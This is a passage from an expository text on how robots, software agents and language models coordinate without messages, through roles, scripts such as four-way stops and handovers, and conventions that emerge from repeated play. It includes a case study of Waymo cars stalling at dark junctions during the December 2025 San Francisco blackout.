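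The opposite mistake does no harm here. If both believe they are intruders, both yield and get 2 each, because they can share the bay. But at a narrow door, two robots that both believe they should wait would stand still. Designers should therefore make the test for ownership strict or lenient depending on which mistake is worse.

### Writing down roles and duties

Larger teams need more than two roles. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, developed MOISE+, in which a designer specifies a team in three parts:

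- The structure lists the roles, how many agents can hold each one, which roles an agent can combine, and who has authority over whom.
- The goals form a tree that shows which goals come in sequence, which can run in parallel and which are alternatives. The designer groups goals into missions that agents can take on.
- The duties link the two, stating which missions the holder of a role may or must take on, and when.

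Hübner and colleagues argue that teams need both structure and goals, because agents with only roles must devise a new plan each time they work together, and those given only plans have no guidance when none of those plans is possible.

*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) gives a small example in which three agents, Jaime, Jomi and Olivier, write a paper:

| Role | Mission | Duty | Agents on the mission |
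|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Manage the paper | May take it on | 1 |
| Writer | Write the sections | Must take it on within a day | 1 to 5 |
| Writer | Collect the references | Must take it on within a day | 1 |

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. Jaime becomes the editor, and Jomi and Olivier become writers.
2. Jaime takes on the management mission. Both writers take on the sections, and Olivier also takes on the references. No goal is available until every mission has enough agents.
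3. Jaime drafts the title, abstract, introduction and section names, then marks this goal as achieved.
4. The writers can now fill in the sections.
5. When they have finished, the agents can write the conclusion and compile the references in parallel.

The agents don't have to negotiate this division of labour, but they rely on a shared record of who has taken on what and which goals are complete. Updating that record is a form of explicit communication. Robots without such a record would need goals whose completion they can see, such as a full trolley by the door.

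The example also shows that roles alone cannot distinguish between agents that hold the same role. Jomi and Olivier both have a duty to collect the references, but only one of them may do it. The shared record lets each see whether the other has already taken the job. Without it, two identical writers would face the same problem as the two cleaning robots, and the designer would have to split their role into "first writer" and "second writer".

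Another model, OperA, treats taking on a role as an explicit social contract, as Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Division of Labor*. The contract makes clear what the agent has agreed to do. But when agents never exchange messages, it helps the others predict that agent's behaviour only if they already know the terms.

### Acts that count as something else

Some acts have an effect only if the person performing them holds a particular role. For example, an editor can make a paper final by marking it as final, but a writer cannot. The philosopher John Searle described rules of this kind with the formula "X counts as Y in context C", and Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot developed a formal logic for them in 1996.

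Suppose one robot in a building is the marshal, and there are two rules:

1. If the marshal parks across the entrance to a corridor, this counts as closing the corridor.
2. Robots must not enter a closed corridor.

The first rule turns a physical fact into an institutional one, and the second attaches a duty to it. Because the rules are separate, designers who later decide that a red lamp should also close the corridor can add another "counts as" rule without changing the duty.

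The marshal parks there mainly to inform the other robots, so although it sends no message over a network, the act is closer to a turn signal than to ordinary movement. To understand it, the other robots must recognise both the act and the role. A robot that mistakes the marshal for a broken-down delivery robot may try to squeeze past, and one that makes the opposite mistake may take a long detour for no reason. A distinctive marking that only the marshal carries would prevent both mistakes.

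### Conflicting roles and empty ones

An agent with two roles can have duties that it cannot fulfil together. Suppose the marshal is also the rescuer, which must go to any robot that has fallen over. If a robot falls at the other end of the building while the corridor is closed, the agent must stay as marshal but leave as rescuer.

MOISE+ offers two remedies: preventing the combination of roles and ranking missions. Roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise, so in the tutorial's football team, a defender cannot also become the goalkeeper. With ranked missions, the marshal leaves the entrance if rescue ranks above guarding. The other robots also need to know this ranking, or they may take the marshal's departure to mean that the corridor is open again.

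If writing the sections and collecting the references each take Olivier 15 hours, and both are due within 24, he will miss one of the deadlines. A ranking only determines which one. To remove the conflict, the designer has to change the deadlines or give one of the jobs to somebody else.

A role may also have no holder. The football team must have exactly one leader, and if the player in that role gives it up, the software reports that the team is no longer complete. The check is stricter in the paper-writing team, where no goal is available, not even drafting the title, if nobody has taken on the references. This reveals the gap early but stops work that could have gone ahead.

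A deputy could take over instead, but without messages it has to judge for itself whether the holder is absent. Suppose the marshal is present 95% of the time, and its deputy fails to notice it on 10% of those occasions. The deputy then sees no marshal 14.5% of the time, although the marshal is absent only 5% of the time. If the deputy steps in whenever it sees no marshal, about two out of three of its takeovers will duplicate the role. Two marshals at one entrance do little harm, but two robots that both believe they have priority at a narrow crossing may collide. In that case the deputy should look several times before taking over, provided its repeated looks do not all fail for the same reason.

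### Roles based on group membership

Ownership changes from one contest to the next, so most robots get a turn. A permanent marker can break the symmetry just as well, but then the same agents always benefit.

Suppose half the robots are red and half are blue, and they meet at random. When a red robot meets a blue one, red fights and blue yields. The rule assigns no roles to two robots of the same colour, so each fights with probability 0.4 as before, and they average 1.2. Red robots then average (4 + 1.2)/2 = 2.6, while blue robots average (0 + 1.2)/2 = 0.6. The rule raises the overall average from 1.2 to 1.6 but halves the average for blue robots. A blue robot still cannot gain by resisting alone, because it gets −3 instead of 0 if it fights a red one.

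Minorities can do even worse. If only a tenth of the robots are blue, a blue robot faces red ones in nine out of ten contests, and its average falls to 0.12.

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that unequal conventions can arise between social groups without prejudice or any difference in ability. When people have to do different things to coordinate, a visible marker such as gender helps them decide who does what, and the resulting convention may favour one group. For robots, the marker could be the manufacturer's brand. It is tempting to use because it is visible and never changes, so robots would seldom mistake their roles.

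Designers can reduce the inequality by rotating the roles. If red has priority on odd dates and blue on even ones, both average 1.6 when the groups are the same size. Giving priority to the owner is better still, because it also settles contests between robots of the same colour. But this rule can also be unequal if, for example, blue robots start from a more distant depot and so usually arrive second. A robot that is the owner in fewer than 30% of its contests earns less than 1.2, so it would have been better off without roles.

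### Roles for language models

Developers often assign roles to language models in a prompt, for example by calling one model the planner and another the reviewer. Yang and colleagues describe this as a degenerate case of an organisational model, because the prompt states duties but nothing makes them binding. Most such teams also exchange messages, so their results show little about what roles achieve without communication, though a few recent experiments are more informative.

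Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that they were playing a single round with copies of themselves. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. In games where the copies had to choose different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better.

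That success is hard to interpret. In the simplest game of this type, identical agents with identical information cannot average more than 0, so the hosted models probably had some difference they could use. The researchers queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, and those labels may have been the difference. In their discussion, however, they describe the copies as having no player number to break the tie.

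Differences between agents are not enough for coordination if they do not divide the work. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten agents name the same number, they cannot reach a target of 57, because their total is a multiple of ten. Riedl gave the agents in some groups personas, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. These agents differed from one another more consistently, but the success rate did not change significantly across 200 groups per condition. Having the persona of a cattle farmer, for instance, does not imply that an agent should adjust its guess while the others keep theirs.

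A role label may have the same weakness. Yuan and colleagues asked two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to collect eight targets in at most ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, the agents collected a target only if exactly one of them chose it, and in another only if both did. With sampling randomness turned off, agents that had to divide the targets never finished, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". They kept choosing the same target, failing, and revising their choice in the same way.

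The researchers then added a fixed series of reasoning steps to both prompts. Each agent first had to state whether the roles already divided the work, and whether each target required the agents to act together, separately or in turn. If they had to act separately, each was to put the targets in order and take the share that matched its role. The percentages show how often the agents then collected all eight targets, again without sampling randomness:

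| Labels | Agents must divide targets | Agents must choose together |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.7% | 100% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% |

The agents therefore needed both distinct labels and the reasoning steps. More randomness was a poor substitute for roles, since even at the highest setting, agents with identical labels divided the targets successfully in only 11.3% of episodes.

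Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice also worked less well. In tests at a moderate level of randomness, these agents succeeded in 72.7% of episodes when they had to divide the targets, compared with 99.3% for agents that used roles and the new reasoning steps. Their predictions in this version were right only about 30% of the time, because each copy may expect the other to take the first target, so both pick the second.

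When one agent saw the list of targets reversed, the two agents still divided the targets in 99.3% of episodes and chose together successfully in 93.3%. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both the same order. But when an episode mixed the two kinds of target, success fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. Both agents also used the same model and reasoning steps in these tests. Companies that want their agents to coordinate this way would have to agree on how a role determines an agent's share of the work, as well as on what to call the roles.

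## Expected sequences of actions

Roles determine who does what, but many tasks also depend on when each agent acts. At a four-way stop, for example, a driver who has watched the other cars arrive knows whose turn it is. Researchers often call a shared expectation about the order of actions a script. An agent that knows the script can infer from the last visible step what should happen next and who should do it.

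### A script as states and events

Formally, a script has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, and a set of events E that the agents can observe. A function δ gives the next state after each event, and a function α gives the expected actor and action in each state. In this example, one robot hands a part to another:

| State | Expected actor and action | Event that moves the script on |
|---|---|---|
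| 1 | Giver holds out the part | Giver's arm stops at the handover point |
| 2 | Receiver grips the part | Receiver's gripper clicks shut |
| 3 | Giver lets go and folds its arm | Giver's gripper opens |

Each robot keeps its own record of the current state. When it observes an event e in state q, it changes the record to δ(q, e) and looks up α to see whether it should act. If both robots start in q₀ and observe the same events in the same order, their records always match, so they don't need to exchange messages or store past events.

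At a four-way stop, the state is the queue of waiting cars. A car joins the back when it stops and leaves the front when it clears the junction. The car at the front is always the expected actor.

The events must be public, as with any rule of the form "when X happens, do Y". The designers must also agree on what follows an event that comes out of turn. The table has no entry for the giver's gripper opening in state 1, so one company's robot might start again while another's waits.

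### When one robot misses a step

If the receiver grips the part but the giver does not detect the click, the receiver moves on to state 3 and waits for the giver to let go. The giver stays in state 2, waiting for the receiver to grip. Both follow the script correctly from the state they have recorded, so they wait forever.

If the giver detects no click, it cannot assume that it missed one. Suppose the receiver fails to grip the part in 20 of 1,000 handovers, and the giver misses 5% of the other 980 clicks, or 49. The giver then detects no click 69 times, and in 20 of those cases (29%) the receiver has no hold on the part.

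One repair is a safe default action, in which the giver keeps holding the part. Another is a timeout, such as letting go after five seconds. A timeout can do more harm than good if both robots have one. For example, if the receiver also gives up after five seconds and opens its gripper to start again, both robots let go at the same time and the part falls.

The robots can also resynchronise at a landmark, a lasting visible sign of how far the script has progressed. The click is over in an instant, but the giver's arm stays extended until the giver has let go, so the receiver can check the arm after five seconds. If the arm has folded, the receiver can take the part away. If it is still extended, the receiver opens its gripper and tries again, which returns both robots to state 2.

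| Repair | Completed | Stuck | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep waiting | 931 | 69 | 0 |
| Giver lets go after five seconds | 980 | 0 | 20 |
| Both let go after five seconds | 931 | 0 | 69 |
| Receiver checks the arm and grips again, up to twice | Nearly 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |

If each extra attempt takes six seconds, checking the arm adds only about 0.4 seconds to the average handover. But the last row assumes the attempts fail independently. If the giver's click sensor is broken, every attempt will fail, so the robots still need a safe default after the third attempt.

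### Working out the next step separately

A script covers only the situations its designer foresaw. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) considered agents that plan for themselves and share a utility function. In each state of a multiagent Markov decision process, the agents act at the same time, and their joint action determines their reward and the probability of each next state. Every agent can therefore calculate which joint actions are best.

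If several joint actions tie for best, the agents need a convention to choose among them. Boutilier's convention uses a fixed order of the agents and a fixed order of each agent's actions, both known to all. From the tied joint actions, every agent keeps those in which the first agent takes its highest-ranked action, then does the same for the second agent, and so on until one joint action remains.

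For the two cleaning robots, A and B, choosing different rooms is worth 10 and choosing the same room is worth 0. The order puts A before B and room 1 before room 2. Both robots find two best joint actions, and both use the order to select the one that sends A to room 1 and B to room 2.

The method fails if the agents' calculations differ even slightly. Suppose A values both joint actions at 10. B also values "A in room 1, B in room 2" at 10, but it rounds distances differently and values the reverse at 10.01. A sees a tie and follows the convention, which sends it to room 1. B sees no tie and chooses the joint action it values more, so it also goes to room 1, and they lose the 10 they would have gained by going to separate rooms.

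The robots could treat values that differ by less than 0.05 as equal. If each robot's estimate of the difference is off by at most 0.01, both will recognise every exact tie. But when the true difference is close to 0.05, one robot may calculate 0.049 and the other 0.051, and they disagree again. Such differences are probably rarer than exact ties, which are common in symmetrical tasks. To rule out these disagreements, a designer could calculate the values once and install the same table in every robot, but separate companies would have to agree on that table.

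An agent's plans should also account for whether the group has settled on a convention yet. Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* therefore adds the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the environment.

Suppose two robots can take a shortcut, which gives them 10 if they choose matching sides and −10 if they don't, or a detour that always gives them 5. They choose sides at random until they match, and then repeat what worked. Once they have matched, the shortcut is better. The first attempt averages 0, but a success makes every later trip worth 10. With two trips left, trying the shortcut gives an average total of 7.5, compared with 10 for taking the detour twice. With four trips left, trying it averages 22.5, compared with 20 for the detours. Robots that ignored the state of the mechanism, which here is whether they have matched, would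 value the shortcut at 10 from the start and take it even with only two trips left.

### Agreements made in the locker room

Robot football requires both fixed sequences and quick decisions. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes a simulated league in which a separate program controls each of a team's 11 players. All 22 players share one unreliable channel, and each can hear at most one message every 0.2 seconds. But a team can plan without restriction before the match and at half-time.

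A team's planning produces a locker-room agreement, a set of rules that every player stores in identical form. It includes formations and set plays. A set play has a trigger event, several roles with an action for each, and a condition for leaving each role.

The referee's announcement of a corner kick triggers a set play. In one set play, five roles each have a place on the field, and the players divide the roles so that they move the least total distance from their usual positions. Each player works out this assignment for itself, much as Boutilier's agents do. The play can go ahead with one place empty, as long as somebody takes the kick. Each player returns to its normal role after kicking the ball successfully or after a fixed time.

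The team changed formation according to the score and the time left. It normally played with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it was behind by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it switched to a formation with four forwards. If it was ahead by that much, it switched to one with eight defenders and no forwards. Every player could keep track of the score and the time, so nobody had to announce the change.

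Stone and Veloso tested parts of the agreement over 38 games each, against a team that had the same basic skills but rigid positions and no set plays:

| Team | Won | Lost | Goals for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set plays only | 28 | 5 | 187–108 |
| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 157–87 |
| Both | 34 | 1 | 223–82 |

These results suggest that team actions fixed in advance can be flexible and robust, contrary to a view that Stone and Veloso cite. Still, a trigger can set off the wrong plan. In the semi-final of the 1997 RoboCup, Stone and Veloso's team was losing to the eventual champions and switched to the attacking formation near the end, as agreed. It lost 6–0, and they thought the score might have been closer without the switch.

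Players could also miss a trigger and continue in the old formation. Any messages they sent therefore included the formation they were using and when they had adopted it, and a player that heard of a more recent change switched too. In a test where one player announced a new formation only once, the whole team took 1.3 seconds on average to switch when that player was a midfielder. When it was the goalkeeper at the far end of the field, where fewer players could hear, the switch took 3.4 seconds on average and 23.8 seconds at most. This repair requires explicit communication. Without it, a player would need an event such as the next kick-off, when it could check the score again.

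### When an agent may drop out

An agent may also leave a script on purpose because it has learned something the others don't know. The theory of joint intentions, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, specifies when it may do so. Roughly, the members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they all want to achieve it and mutually believe that they all want to. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer applies. A member that privately discovers one of these things may stop working towards the goal, but must try to make the discovery known to the others.

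Suppose two drivers travel in convoy because only the one in front knows the way. If the lead driver hears that the destination has closed, they may give up the trip, but they must first tell the other driver why.

Nicholas Jennings argued in 1993 that all coordination relies on commitments and rules for reconsidering them. He called these rules "conventions", though Lewis used the word in a different sense. In later work on industrial systems, Jennings separated the shared goal from the plan for reaching it. Agents may drop the plan and keep the goal if the result is already available, if the plan would not produce it, or if one of them cannot carry out a step or has failed to. In the handover, a receiver with a jammed gripper should abandon the script, but the giver may still be able to deliver the part by putting it on a table.

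The duty to inform the others is hard to fulfil without messages. Stone and Veloso note that talking takes far less time than driving in the convoy example, whereas a footballer that waits for confirmation may miss the ball. They also cite work on simulated helicopter combat, where an agent that needs an answer from a teammate could be paralysed if an enemy shoots the teammate down. Even when agents can send messages, unreliable delivery means they cannot guarantee mutual belief, as the two generals' problem shows. Agents that cannot talk can still give up in a way that others will notice. For example, the receiver with the jammed gripper could fold its arm, provided both designers have agreed that a folded arm means it has given up.

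### Social practices and electronic institutions

The handover script fixes every step, which would be too rigid for many everyday activities. In the 2010s, Frank Dignum and colleagues adapted the sociological idea of a social practice for software agents. A practice combines a setting, the roles and norms that apply there, the usual order of the main steps, and the meaning of certain actions. A visit to the doctor, for instance, normally runs from a greeting to questions, an examination and advice, but the doctor and patient can decide how to get from one step to the next.

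Several features of the setting activate a practice, so an agent can miss one and still recognise the practice. Suppose a practice has four cues, and each robot independently notices each cue with probability 0.95. If a robot must notice all four, two robots will both recognise the practice 66% of the time. If any three are enough, they will both recognise it 97% of the time. However, requiring only three cues also makes a robot more likely to mistake a different setting for the right one.

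Electronic institutions, which Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and others developed from the 1990s onwards, make scripts much stricter. Their early work modelled a fish auction. An institution consists of scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment. Each scene is a script whose events are messages, and it specifies which messages each role may send in each state. Software between the agents and the institution blocks any message that the current state does not allow. Agents can't act on conflicting records of the state for long, because the institution's record is authoritative. The approach requires a central system and a channel that all the agents use, so it suits an online market better than a street.

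Without such rules, language models can exchange far more messages than a task requires. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents arrange meetings for a professor and students or teaching assistants. When both agents ran on GPT-5.4 and wrote to each other directly, arranging a meeting with a single student took an average of 162 messages, although a few would have been enough. The agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking the meeting, because nothing marked the end of the conversation.

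Group chats reduced the number of messages, but agents still talked over one another. In one illustration, Alice proposes Tuesday, Bob accepts, and Cara asks for Wednesday. Alice replies to Bob before she has seen Cara's message, and Bob replies to Cara before he has seen Alice's. Everyone receives the messages in the same order, but each agent replies after seeing a different number of them. Chugh and colleagues suggest contracts that specify who may speak next, about what, and when to stop, but have not tested these contracts.

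### The four-way stop in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Drivers there are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so traffic at those junctions depended on a script, rather than a light, to set the order of turns.

Waymo's cars had the right rule for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they treat these signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests for staff to confirm that they had made the safest choice. So many requests came in that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer, which added to the congestion. Remote staff give advice but do not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi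 risk in emergencies* (2025).

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says they were inoperable for at least two minutes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic.

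The trouble seems to have come from an extra step that other drivers could not see. When a car reaches the front of the queue, the others expect it to go. If it waits for confirmation, they see only that it is not taking its turn, and the script does not specify how long to wait before going around it. People can settle this with a wave, but a driverless car has no obvious equivalent.

Fortune (2025) reported that driverless cars commonly stop by default when unsure. This usually makes sense for a single car, but the blackout made many cars unsure at once. At the time of the hearing, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If 1,500 cars requested help at the same time and each request took an operator one minute, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes. The actual requests came in over several hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars performed well early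 in the blackout and that requests piled up towards evening.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park, which was a better default because it cleared the lanes. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without asking for help. This removes the hidden step of asking, but it relies on a central message reaching the cars.

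A different script applies when a police officer directs traffic by hand, as happened at some junctions during the blackout. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, one of which concerned this situation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says that Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

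Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of an officer who has raised a hand to stop it. If the raised hand is an event in a script, the car enters a waiting state and stays there until the officer waves it on, even if a van blocks its view. A program that only checks whether a hand is currently up would set off as soon as the officer lowered it.

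## How conventions form through repeated play

Agents can also arrive at a convention that nobody planned, by meeting repeatedly and adjusting to the results. This is useful when designers cannot name the options in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagine robots that have worked in a factory for five years when new parts arrive. The robots must join the parts with one of two attachment widgets, both introduced three years ago. Either widget works, but robots that choose different ones face a costly conversion when they bring their parts together. The original programmer could not have written "use widget A", but could have written a general rule for choosing between options the robots have tried.

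### The highest cumulative reward rule

Shoham and Tennenholtz call their rule highest cumulative reward. In each round, two randomly chosen agents meet and play a game. Each agent then adds up the payoffs it remembers receiving from each action, and switches if the other action has the higher total. An agent needs no knowledge of the game, its partner's identity or how the rest of the population behaves.

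Take an agent in the corridor game, where a match is worth 1 and a mismatch −1. It starts on the right and remembers every meeting:

| Meeting | Agent | Partner | Payoff | Total for right | Total for left | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | Right | Left | −1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left | −1 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 4 | Left | Left | 1 | −1 | 1 | Left |
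| 5 | Left | Right | −1 | −1 | 0 | Left |

After the third meeting, the agent switches to the left, which it has never tried, because the left's total payoff of 0 is higher than the right's −1. After the fifth, the left's total is one higher than the right's, and the agent has met one more partner on the left (three) than on the right (two). Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that these two differences are always equal in this game, so an agent that only adds up its own payoffs behaves as if it were copying the majority of its past partners.

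They also proved that if every agent follows the rule and has a long but finite memory, the probability that the population has reached a convention, which it then never leaves, approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. The proof relies on a particular sequence of meetings. Two agents on the same side meet each other repeatedly until everyone else's memory has run out. One of them then meets the others in turn, and any agent on the opposite side gets a payoff of −1 and switches. This sequence is extremely unlikely, but it can start from any situation, so the agents will eventually agree.

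The theorem also covers the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents end up cooperating. Two defectors get −2 each, which leads them to try cooperation. Once everyone cooperates, each agent gets 1 per meeting, so under the rule it keeps cooperating and never discovers that it could get 3 by defecting. Agents that calculated their best reply would defect.

### How long agreement takes

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can guarantee a convention among n agents in fewer than on the order of n log n rounds. This is because only two agents play in each round, and an agent that has not yet played still has its random starting action. With 100 agents, the expected number that have never played falls below one after about 230 rounds. With 1,000 agents, this takes about 3,450 rounds, or 15 times as many.

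In simulations of the coordination game, their rule came close to this limit. With a suitable memory, all n agents agreed in fewer than 3n log n rounds, or about 1,400 rounds for 100 agents. Adding more possible conventions reduced success only moderately, since their number had to more than quadruple to halve the number of successful trials.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rule was too slow for most practical purposes, probably because defectors rarely meet each other when most agents cooperate. If two defectors remain among 98 cooperators, only one of the 4,950 possible pairings brings them together and gives both a reason to switch. In 196 pairings, a defector meets a cooperator. The defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 3, which may turn the cooperator into a defector. The theorem guarantees eventual cooperation, but a designer who needs it within a reasonable time would do better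 to use sanctions.

### Why forgetting helps

Most of the simulations used 100 agents that started with random actions. Over 800 rounds, each agent had 16 meetings on average. When the agents remembered everything, more than 85% of them agreed by the end in 3,010 of 4,000 trials (75%). When they cleared their memories after every switch, they reached that level of agreement in 3,298 trials (82%).

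Old observations can mislead an agent because they date from when the population was still divided. Suppose six of an agent's first eight partners keep left and two keep right, and that 80% of the population keeps right from then on. If the agent remembers every partner, it must meet five more who keep right than who keep left before it switches. This takes about eight meetings, or more than 400 rounds. An agent that remembers only its last five partners switches once three of them have kept right, which usually takes about four meetings, or 200 rounds.

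Too short a memory is also harmful, because the agent then judges from a tiny sample. With 100 agents, a memory of 200 to 300 rounds worked best, a span in which each agent has four to six meetings. Clearing everyone's memory at fixed intervals slowed agreement unless the agents rarely reconsidered their actions.

Outdated evidence does not fully explain why clearing memory after a switch helped. In this game, an agent with full memory switches as soon as the other side leads by a single meeting, so clearing its memory removes only that lead. The agent will then switch back after one contrary meeting instead of two. Shoham and Tennenholtz admit that they could not fully explain some of their results mathematically.

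### Comparing update rules

Switching conventions is often expensive, for example when a company has to change its operating system. Walker and Wooldridge, in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore compared 16 rules by how often agents switched as well as by how well they agreed. Their 100 agents searched a grid for food and could attack one another for it. To reduce the fighting, they needed a convention that gave priority to the agent on the right, on the left, above or below. Each agent began with one of these four conventions at random.

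The 16 rules combined four ways of using experience with four sizes of majority. This table shows the average share of agents using the most popular convention after about 300 interactions, and the largest number of switches by any agent:

| Rule | Agreement, simple majority | Agreement, double majority | Most switches, simple | Most switches, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of past partners | 75% | 73% | 9 | 5 |
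| The same, clearing memory after a switch | 82% | 77% | 20 | 11 |
| Share memories with agents of the same type | 76% | 75% | 57 | 24 |
| Share memories of a successful convention | 99% | 80% | 26 | 4 |

The rule that reached 99% agreement relies on explicit communication. Without it, the best rule made agents more reluctant to switch conventions after each switch. An agent might first need a simple majority, then twice as many observations, and so on. This produced 84% agreement, and no agent switched more than five times. Full agreement was hard to reach in this world partly because agents that ran out of energy died, and their replacements arrived with a random convention and no memories.

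### Which convention lasts when agents make mistakes

A population that follows the highest cumulative reward rule never leaves a convention as long as no agent makes a mistake. H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) studies what happens when agents sometimes do. Its model, adaptive play, can describe northbound and southbound robots meeting in a corridor. Before each meeting, the northbound robot looks at a random ten of the last 30 meetings and chooses the best reply to the sides the southbound robots took. The southbound robot does the same with the northbound robots' choices.

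Without errors, the robots eventually settle on one side. If they all saw the same complete record, they could keep changing sides together, like the two blocked robots that always switch. Their partial samples differ, so some robots change sides while others stay, which breaks the cycle.

If each robot takes the wrong side 1% of the time, every convention will eventually break down, but some will break down much more often than others. A convention is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the population still follows it for a substantial share of the time as errors become vanishingly rare. One can find the stochastically stable conventions by counting how many errors it takes to leave each convention.

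In the version of the corridor game where matching on the left is worth 3 and matching on the right is worth 1, a robot should keep right only if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will. When everyone keeps right, four errors in a sample of ten make left the better reply, but when everyone keeps left, it takes seven errors to make right the better reply. The chance that at least four of 30 actions are errors is about 1 in 4,500, compared with about 1 in 60 million for at least seven. Over a very long period, the robots therefore keep left almost all the time. If both sides are worth the same, leaving either one takes the same number of errors, so neither has a lasting advantage.

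The convention that lasts may not be the best one. In the stag hunt from Miller's objection to Lewis, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a lone attempt is worth 0. Suppose that hares are worth 1.5 instead of 1. Hunting stag is then worthwhile only if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to join in. Three errors in a sample of ten are enough to move the hunters from stags to hares, while moving them back takes eight. In the long run they catch hares, although both would be better off with stags. Young proved that in coordination games with two players and two actions, adaptive play favours the convention that an agent would do better to follow if it thought the other was equally likely to take either action.

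This prediction may take too long to come true to be useful to a designer. A fleet that starts on the worse side of the corridor could stay there for its whole working life. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a faulty update could cause many robots to make errors on the same day.

### Committed minorities

Some agents may deliberately depart from a convention and keep doing so. If there are enough of these committed agents, they can get everyone else to adopt their alternative. The number required, called the critical mass, depends on how the others learn.

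Suppose everyone in a large population keeps right, agents meet at random, and each ordinary agent follows the majority of its last five partners. Then 20% of the agents commit to keeping left, whatever their partners do. About 6% of the ordinary agents soon meet at least three left-keepers in their last five encounters and switch. This brings the total on the left to 25%, so about 10% of ordinary agents now keep left. The total rises to 28%, 31% and 34%, and eventually everyone keeps left. If only 10% of the agents are committed, the total levels off at about 11%. The critical mass, meaning the committed share needed to overturn the convention, is roughly 16.5% for this rule. With a memory of three partners it is about 11%, so the short memories that help agents agree also make their convention easier to overturn.

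In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) cite a critical mass of 25% from experiments with people and 10% to 40% from theoretical models. They also note that people in one experiment reached a single convention when anyone could meet anyone, but not when each person had only a few fixed neighbours. Different groups of neighbours can settle on different conventions, which then persist side by side.

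Committed agents that move around can overcome such local agreement. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents on grids and other networks. Ordinary agents followed the majority of what they had recently seen nearby, while a committed minority never changed its convention and could swap places with neighbours. In many set-ups, the whole population adopted the minority's convention if the simulation ran long enough, so the time this took was the more useful measure. Movement shortened it more than any other factor. However, the model gives the minority a considerable advantage because no agents are equally committed to the old convention.

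### Language models that see only past choices

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions through repeated play. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed the choices and scores from its last five meetings but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. The agents exchanged no messages apart from the letters they picked.

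Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round, with more meetings per round in larger populations. Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of as many as 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations in other tests that used all 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when single agents showed no clear preference. Llama 3.1 agents developed this bias when choosing between Q and M. In their first meeting, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they nearly always switched. A preference for M appeared in the third meeting, among agents that had failed twice. Those that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of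 the time. M's overall share rose to 56%. As more agents picked M, more of them succeeded with it, and its lead grew.

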